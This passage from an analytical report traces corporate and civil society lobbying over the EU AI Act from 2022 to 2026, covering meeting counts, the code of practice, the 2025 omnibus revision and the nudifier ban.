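- Providers should be able to make safety updates without a new conformity assessment.
- Drafting job advertisements or exam questions should not count as high-risk.

Perrigo reports that several changes OpenAI had proposed later appeared in the "final text", meaning the position Parliament adopted in June 2023. Parliament had dropped the amendment on generated text and put foundation models under a separate, shorter set of duties. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of EDRi told him. Daniel Leufer of Access Now said that a new exemption for systems that only assist human decisions closely matched what OpenAI wanted.

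OpenAI replied that EU policymakers had asked it in 2022 for an overview of how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely, and that it had commented on the draft drawing on that experience. It said it supported the EU's goal of safe AI and continued to engage with policymakers. A spokesperson said the company had favoured the separate category for foundation models.

The documents prove what OpenAI wanted, but not that OpenAI caused the changes. In March 2023, six months after the white paper, the rapporteurs were still proposing to class ChatGPT-like systems as high-risk, and Voss objected that this would cover many harmless activities. Many other companies wanted an exemption for minor uses. OpenAI did not get its first request, because the Council's position of December 2022 kept the condition about misuse.

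### What the meeting counts show

Schyns and Corporate Europe Observatory tried to measure lobbyists' access by counting meetings. For both studies, the observatory used records that Parltrack, a database of Parliament's activities, had collected from MEPs' declarations. The observatory kept meetings whose title or subject field mentioned AI in any language, and used public information to sort the lobbyists by type. *Byte by byte* (2023) also covers meetings that commissioners and their cabinets reported.

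| | MEPs, to mid-January 2023 | MEPs, January to mid-October 2023 | Senior Commission officials, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings on AI | 1,012 | 277 | 97 |
| With industry and trade associations | 56% | 67% (185) | 87% (84) |
| With civil society | 13% | About 10% | 12% (12) |

In the first study, Google had the most meetings with MEPs, 28, followed by BEUC with 18 and Microsoft with 14. EDRi had 11 and AlgorithmWatch, a German research and campaign group, had nine. Google's meetings were less than 3 per cent of the total, and the 551 lobbyists on the list averaged fewer than two each. "Industry" here also includes Siemens and Bosch, which might buy general models and so have different interests from Google's.

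March was the busiest month of 2023, with 67 meetings, just as the rapporteurs were proposing rules for systems like ChatGPT. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven meetings that month, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. This timing suggests more strongly than the annual shares do that companies were responding to particular proposals.

The counts support the claim that business had more reported access than civil society, especially to the Commission, but they are a less reliable measure of the size of the gap. Reporting was voluntary for most MEPs, and the far-right Identity and Democracy group reported no meetings on AI. The Greens and the Left accounted for nearly half of all civil society meetings, so if their members were more diligent about reporting, the true business share would be higher. A keyword search also misses a meeting recorded as "digital policy" and includes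 one about AI research funding. The first study counted meetings that mentioned Parliament's special committee on AI. This criterion is missing from the second study's method, so the rise from 56 to 67 per cent may partly reflect the change in coding.

The figures don't show what anyone said or whether it persuaded the listener. In the 2023 total, a courtesy visit also counts the same as a detailed discussion of Article 28b, Parliament's article on foundation models. Documents released under freedom of information rules reveal more, but MEPs, unlike the Commission, don't have to answer requests about their meetings. The observatory had to obtain the companies' trilogue papers from the Swedish government.

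Meta sent member states a 134-page document that set out the three institutions' texts next to its own preferred version and gave its reasons. On 13 October 2023, Microsoft wrote that the Act should cover only the most capable foundation models. Four days later, the press reported that negotiators were discussing such a tier. The observatory infers that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks, which is plausible, though Microsoft could also have guessed where the debate was going.

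### From no rules to two tiers

Slovenia, which then held the Council presidency, included the first article on general-purpose AI in a draft of the Act in November 2021. France, which held the presidency next, proposed in 2022 that providers check their own systems against a lighter version of the high-risk rules. Minutes of 17 May show that some governments welcomed the proposal and others wanted general-purpose AI left out.

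The Council's compromise of December 2022 applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI in principle, but left the Commission to decide which ones after a consultation and an impact assessment, delaying the decision by at least a year and a half. The institute and its allies had won recognition that developers might need duties, while the companies had won the delay and an exemption for providers that ruled out high-risk uses of their systems.

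The Council's definition lists the same functions in the same order as the institute's draft, from image and speech recognition to translation. This resemblance is weak evidence of the institute's influence, because the Slovenian draft was several months older than the institute's proposed wording and the institute credited Voss with suggesting a version of the recommendation.

The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 then changed the debate. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) notes that the chatbot's popularity surprised EU legislators. MEPs had also been considering whether to postpone the issue, and were divided. The Greens and the Left wanted to class systems with indeterminate uses as high-risk, while the liberal group Renew wanted providers to meet only the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The conservative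 ECR group wanted no duties for general-purpose systems as such.

Article 28b, which Parliament adopted in June 2023, would have required providers of foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, check training data and report on environmental impact, without classifying the models as high-risk by default. Providers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had used. EDRi thought this covered too little. Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the copyright and environmental duties, and Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts. In August the US government suggested that these experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

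European companies then joined the opposition. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and adviser to the Paris start-up Mistral AI, wrote that the rules would effectively ban European language models. He helped start an open letter in which 150 companies warned of disproportionate costs and a productivity gap with the United States. Mistral had raised €105 million four weeks after its launch in May 2023, and Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models, later raised $500 million. Brakel and Uuk disputed the economic argument, saying that Europe lagged because it lacked investment, talent and computing power, and that strict safety rules had not stopped commercial aviation from growing.

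In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for foundation models instead of binding rules. Developers would publish "model cards", short descriptions of a model and its limits. Model cards had existed since 2019 and relied on the developer's own judgement. The three governments argued that the law normally regulates products, not the models inside them. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* replied that OpenAI sells access to its models as a product, and that companies can leave a voluntary code, as X had left the EU's code on disinformation.

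Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* blamed the three governments' resistance on lobbying by large American companies, citing visits by their chief executives. For France, Mistral is a better-supported explanation. The French government had proposed duties for general-purpose AI in 2022, but by late 2023 it had a national company to protect, and O was handling that company's EU relations. Mistral and the American companies were competitors but shared an interest in weaker rules.

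The December 2023 deal set basic duties for all providers of general-purpose models. They must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers are exempt from some of the documentation. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can designate other models.

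| Demand | Who made it | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general models | Future of Life Institute, digital rights groups, AI Now Institute | Accepted |
| No specific section on general-purpose AI | Microsoft (2022) | Rejected |
| High-risk status for general-purpose AI | Greens, the Left | Rejected |
| Assessment by an outside body before sale | Future of Life Institute | Rejected |
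| Know-your-customer checks | Future of Life Institute | Rejected |
| An AI Office | Parliament, Future of Life Institute | Accepted, but inside the Commission |
| No duty to disclose copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Largely rejected; a summary of training content is compulsory |
| Duties only for the most capable models | Microsoft (October 2023) | Accepted for the duties on systemic risk |
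| No special tier for advanced models | Google (October 2023) | Rejected |
| Codes of conduct instead of binding rules | France, Germany, Italy | Rejected, but a voluntary code can help to show compliance |

Neither the institute's draft articles nor OpenAI's white paper contained a computing threshold, so the 10^25 figure cannot be traced to them.

### The charge of capture

In February 2023 Schyns called it "highly unlikely" that the trilogue would produce strict duties for general-purpose AI, and described this as a victory for the technology companies. The forecast of further delay was wrong, since ten months later the negotiators agreed on binding duties without waiting for the Commission to design them. Whether the duties are strict is harder to judge, because they go well beyond what the companies requested in 2022 but fall short of the high-risk rules and require no outside assessment.

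Corporate Europe Observatory still maintains in *Coded for Privileged Access* that companies succeeded in weakening key obligations. Some evidence supports this. Parliament would have required every provider of a foundation model to reduce foreseeable risks, whereas the Act limits the duties on systemic risk to the top tier. Independent experts also lost the role that Parliament had given them, as Microsoft had asked. But the observatory's claim is hard to test because so many outcomes would fit it. In November 2023 the observatory had written that scrapping the rules, severely weakening them or postponing the Act would all benefit the companies. The largest companies also lost on the copyright summary, which they had all contested.

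The observatory also complained that talk of existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, had gained the companies political access and credit for voluntary promises while distracting from present harms. AlgorithmWatch likewise called speculation about doom a "red herring".

In the institute's papers, Brakel and Uuk warned about biological and cyber weapons, but also about discrimination, disinformation and invented answers. They wanted binding law because they did not trust companies to police themselves. This set the institute apart from the companies, which offered voluntary promises, though the companies may still have benefited from its warnings. AlgorithmWatch, on the other side of this argument, also demanded rules for general-purpose AI, so the two were close on the legislation itself. Both then had to watch how a code of practice would turn the Act's short list of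 duties into detailed instructions.

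## Lobbying over the code of practice and the revision of the Act, 2024 to 2026

### Who had access to the drafters

The voluntary code of practice sets out how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act. The Commission appointed thirteen experts to write it, and from September 2024 they took comments from about 1,000 participants in plenary sessions and workshops, according to Euronews.

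Some participants had much more access to the experts than others. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, draws on lobby papers and interviews with insiders, several of them anonymous. It found that model developers had their own workshops with the working group chairs. Fifteen of the invited companies, nearly half, were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and sources said they never received the promised minutes.

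Participants in the plenaries could not unmute themselves or post comments. They had to submit questions beforehand and vote on them, and the Commission's AI Office normally considered the top ten. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 said officials were by then telling the groups that only minor changes were possible.

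Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers, which was true by headcount. There is also good reason to hold separate consultations with the companies that must carry out the measures. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society. But this doesn't explain why the other participants could not read the minutes. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati objected in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was again giving a few American companies privileged access as the text neared completion.

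The two campaign groups also objected to the contractors that helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, the lead contractor, received a Microsoft partner award in late 2024 while it was working on the code. Accenture, a partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought the second contractor, Intellera. The third, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had all the large American technology companies as paying members. Insiders said the contractors reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. This would have given the contractors some influence over what the drafters noticed, but the report gives no example of a slanted summary.

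Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, told the groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but may be politically problematic. Wavestone cited its customers' privacy, and the Commission and the other two contractors did not reply before publication. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that the groups then took the matter to the European Ombudswoman.

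### What changed between drafts, and who signed

Meta called the second draft of the code "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper in early 2025, and its top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. Google and Microsoft told member states that the draft went beyond the Act. In April the US government's mission to the EU called the code too burdensome and pressed for a pause in applying the Act.

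The second draft divided risks into systemic risks, which providers had to assess and reduce, and additional risks, which they could choose to consider. Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved to the optional group, and the third draft moved it. The experts also weakened the copyright measures. They replaced a duty to check the copyright status of datasets bought from others with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Instead of a ban on infringing uses, the third draft required reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

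Two companies made a precise request and the next draft granted it, which is better evidence of influence than a count of meetings. The shared wording shows that the companies coordinated or copied from a common source. It doesn't show what persuaded the experts, who may have accepted the legal argument that the draft exceeded the Act. But the companies had leverage that no other participant had, because a voluntary code achieves little if the main providers refuse to sign. One civil society representative thought the drafters would concede "enough to get them to sign". Reporters Without Borders walked out, while others stayed because they feared the text would become even weaker.

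The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Its web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, which had objected most loudly, is not on the list despite the concessions.

Groups concerned with extreme risks did better than those concerned with discrimination. Under the final safety chapter, providers of the most advanced models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless they cannot find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

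The Future of Life Institute had wanted outside assessment of general-purpose systems since 2022, but legislators left it out of the Act. The code of practice met part of that demand, though only for the top tier of models and only for companies that sign. Many other participants could have asked for the same thing, so the institute cannot take sole credit. Risto Uuk, the institute's head of EU policy and research, also criticised the process, telling Corporate Europe Observatory that the Commission was trying to be friendly to business but was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech".

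### Late standards and the call for a pause

Companies can also shape the rules through technical standards, because they send experts to the private committees that write them. Companies that follow official standards are presumed to comply with the Act, unlike those that follow only the code of practice.

*AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, describes the delays in setting standards for high-risk systems. The Commission requested the standards from the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023. The two bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025 and a second in August 2025. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared. The missed deadlines were the best argument for postponing the law, because nobody could yet say in detail how a provider should comply, but they do not show that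 companies slowed the work down.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission in an open letter to halt the duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models for two years. A Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect in August as planned. But on 19 November the Commission published the AI omnibus, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would delay the high-risk duties. A separate data omnibus, published the same day, would loosen rules on personal data and cookies. Parliament was still working on the data omnibus in June 2026.

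Days before the proposal, more than a hundred civil society organisations and trade unions urged the Commission in an open letter not to reopen the EU's digital laws.

### Comparing lobby papers with the proposal

In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* compared the proposals with papers that companies and their associations had sent to the Commission and governments. The table follows three of the matches it found on the AI Act through to the final law.

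| Subject | What lobby papers asked for | Commission, November 2025 | Law of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | DigitalEurope: at least 12 months after standards appear. Meta: pause the whole Act | When standards are ready, with final dates in December 2027 and August 2028 | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Registering systems that providers exempt from the high-risk rules | DigitalEurope: abolish all registration. DOT Europe: abolish it for exempted systems | Abolished for exempted systems | Kept, but providers supply less information |
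| Using sensitive personal data to correct bias | Google: allow it for all AI systems and general-purpose models | Extended beyond high-risk systems | Allowed for all systems and models where "strictly necessary" |

The resemblance is close, especially between DOT Europe's request on registration and the proposal. The two groups conclude that the Commission was adopting key messages of the technology lobby. But similar text can have other explanations. The standards were late, and an official who had never met a lobbyist might have suggested a delay for that reason. Governments and other industries were also asking for changes. On automated decisions, part of the data omnibus, the two groups themselves credit insurers rather than technology companies with the decisive lobbying. And because they started from the Commission's changes and looked for papers that matched, they gave less attention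 to requests that failed, such as Meta's call for a pause or DigitalEurope's demand to scrap registration altogether.

To show that a company's lobbying changed the text, researchers would need drafts from before and after the company intervened, or internal records of why officials made the change. The evidence from the third draft of the code comes closer to this standard than the omnibus comparison does.

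The comparison gives the reasons in the companies' papers but no replies from the companies. DigitalEurope wanted "sufficient time for adaptation". DOT Europe argued that a provider with concrete reasons for considering its system harmless should not have to register it. Google wrote that developers need a common legal basis for finding discrimination in systems of any risk class. Google's argument has some merit, because a company can hardly test whether software treats ethnic groups equally without knowing which group each person belongs to. The campaign groups answer that attempts to correct discrimination this way are often ineffective and give companies a pretext for gathering more sensitive data.

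They also found that Meta had met MEPs from three right-wing and far-right groups 38 times since the 2024 election, compared with one meeting with a far-right MEP in the previous term. Part of this rise may come from better reporting, since Parliament now requires all MEPs to publish their meetings with lobbyists. Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, so those groups' votes were not decisive. It also rejected the plan to abolish registration.

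### Delay and registration

The Council and Parliament both replaced the Commission's flexible timetable with fixed dates. According to a European Parliament briefing (2026), the Council also restored registration, in a simpler form, and the stricter test for using sensitive data. BEUC had opposed the delay outright. *AI Omnibus*, its paper for the trilogue in April 2026, asked that any postponement at least be unconditional and non-renewable. BEUC got the fixed dates, though legislators could still vote for another delay.

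The postponement may have effects that last well beyond the new deadline. According to Recital 39 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider that has sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline may keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. BEUC had also opposed lengthening this grace period.

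Campaigners preserved most of the registration requirements that the Commission had proposed to remove. Daniel Leufer of Access Now had called the proposal the "most ridiculous loophole in the AI Act". Authorities could still have requested a provider's assessment, but without a public register neither they nor anyone else would have known which systems to ask about. The law keeps the register because, according to recital 22, it "remains crucial" for public accountability. BEUC also wanted entries detailed enough for outsiders to check whether an exemption was justified, but the law does not require this.

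### AI inside regulated products

Many products, such as toys, lifts, medical devices and machines, already have their own EU safety laws. The AI Act adds requirements when AI performs a safety function in one of these products. Manufacturers complained that they had to satisfy two sets of rules.

The European Parliament took their side more fully than the Council did. In a press release of 26 March 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Parliament argued for less stringent duties where a product law already applied. BEUC warned the same day that children's toys, smartwatches and medical devices could escape essential checks (*Narrowed AI Act scope risks fragmentation and leaves major consumer risks unaddressed*, 2026).

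This issue held up the negotiations. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that observers had expected a deal in late April. The deal came on 7 May, after nine hours of talks in the third trilogue. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* reports that an exemption for machinery was a key German demand. Arba Kokalari, the Swedish conservative who led the negotiations for Parliament, said that Parliament had wanted to move 12 product laws out of the Act's direct scope but the Council had accepted only machinery. She denied that this was a favour to Germany, saying that "many European companies have complained" about the overlap.

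Machines now fall under their own safety law, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to it that apply by 2 August 2028. Toys and medical devices remain under the Act. But by August 2027 the Commission must specify where the Act's requirements can be relaxed for other products whose own laws protect people equally well. BEUC fears that this power will lead to further deregulation. The legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI used only for convenience, user assistance or better performance does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

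The machinery exemption mainly benefits manufacturers, and a government with a large machine-building industry fought for it. The exemption therefore fits poorly with accounts that attribute the omnibus to American technology companies.

### The ban on sexual deepfakes

One change made the Act stricter by banning "nudifier" systems, which create intimate images of real people without their consent. Parliament called for the ban after a scandal over sexual images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal and the other lead negotiator, credited Parliament with fighting for it. No institution opposed the ban in principle. BEUC welcomed it cautiously but warned that careless wording could make open-source general-purpose models illegal, since users can adapt many of them to produce such images.

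The final text deals with this by distinguishing between kinds of provider. It bans selling a system intended for this purpose, or one from which such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them. What counts as reasonable depends partly on how the provider releases the system, and the recitals give open-source release as an example. Users break the law only if they set out to make such material. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

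### Verdicts on the revision

Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, many more than in March, according to the European Parliament's *EP approves simplification measures and "nudifier" app ban* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were originally due to apply.

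Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported critics' view that Europe was caving in to large technology companies. BEUC gave a more mixed judgement in *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026), writing that negotiators had "blocked the most harmful proposed changes" but that the deal still delayed key protections, freed machinery from closer scrutiny and let companies process more sensitive data.

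Others thought the revision did too little. Technology lobbyists were already asking for further cuts in December 2025, before Parliament and the Council had settled their positions, and Kokalari faulted the Council for lacking ambition. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes a similar complaint from outside industry. She thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they only gave Brussels more time. Her point holds for most of the high-risk requirements, whose content the omnibus barely changed, but is less true of machinery or of the systems that the grace period will leave outside the rules.

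### The campaign for a law on AI at work

The omnibus did not address the trade unions' main demand, a separate directive on algorithms at work, which ETUC had sought since 2022. The unions pursued it through Parliament instead. In December 2025, MEPs voted to ask the Commission for a law on algorithmic management, meaning software that assigns, monitors or evaluates work. The Commission must respond to such a vote but does not have to propose a law.

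The Commission chose to deal with algorithmic management in a broader Quality Jobs Act, and opened a second round of consultation with employers and unions in July 2026. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) reported on 30 November that the Commission's vice-president Roxana Mînzatu hoped to adopt the proposal, with a chapter on the subject, in early December.

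They argue that existing laws leave gaps. A scheduling system can comply with data protection rules and still set unreasonable targets, and the EU's directive on platform work doesn't cover conventional employers. Like ETUC, they want collective bargaining over how employers introduce and design such systems, because workers who hear of a system shortly before its installation have no real influence. They answer the objection that this would slow innovation by citing an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consultation with workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains.

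The Commission had still not published the proposal on 1 December, when 800 workers from construction, transport, hospitality and food production rallied outside its headquarters. EFBWW, the European federation of building and woodworkers' unions, listed its demands for the rally as limits on subcontracting, rules for labour intermediaries and stronger inspections. Algorithmic management will therefore have to compete with other union priorities in the same law.
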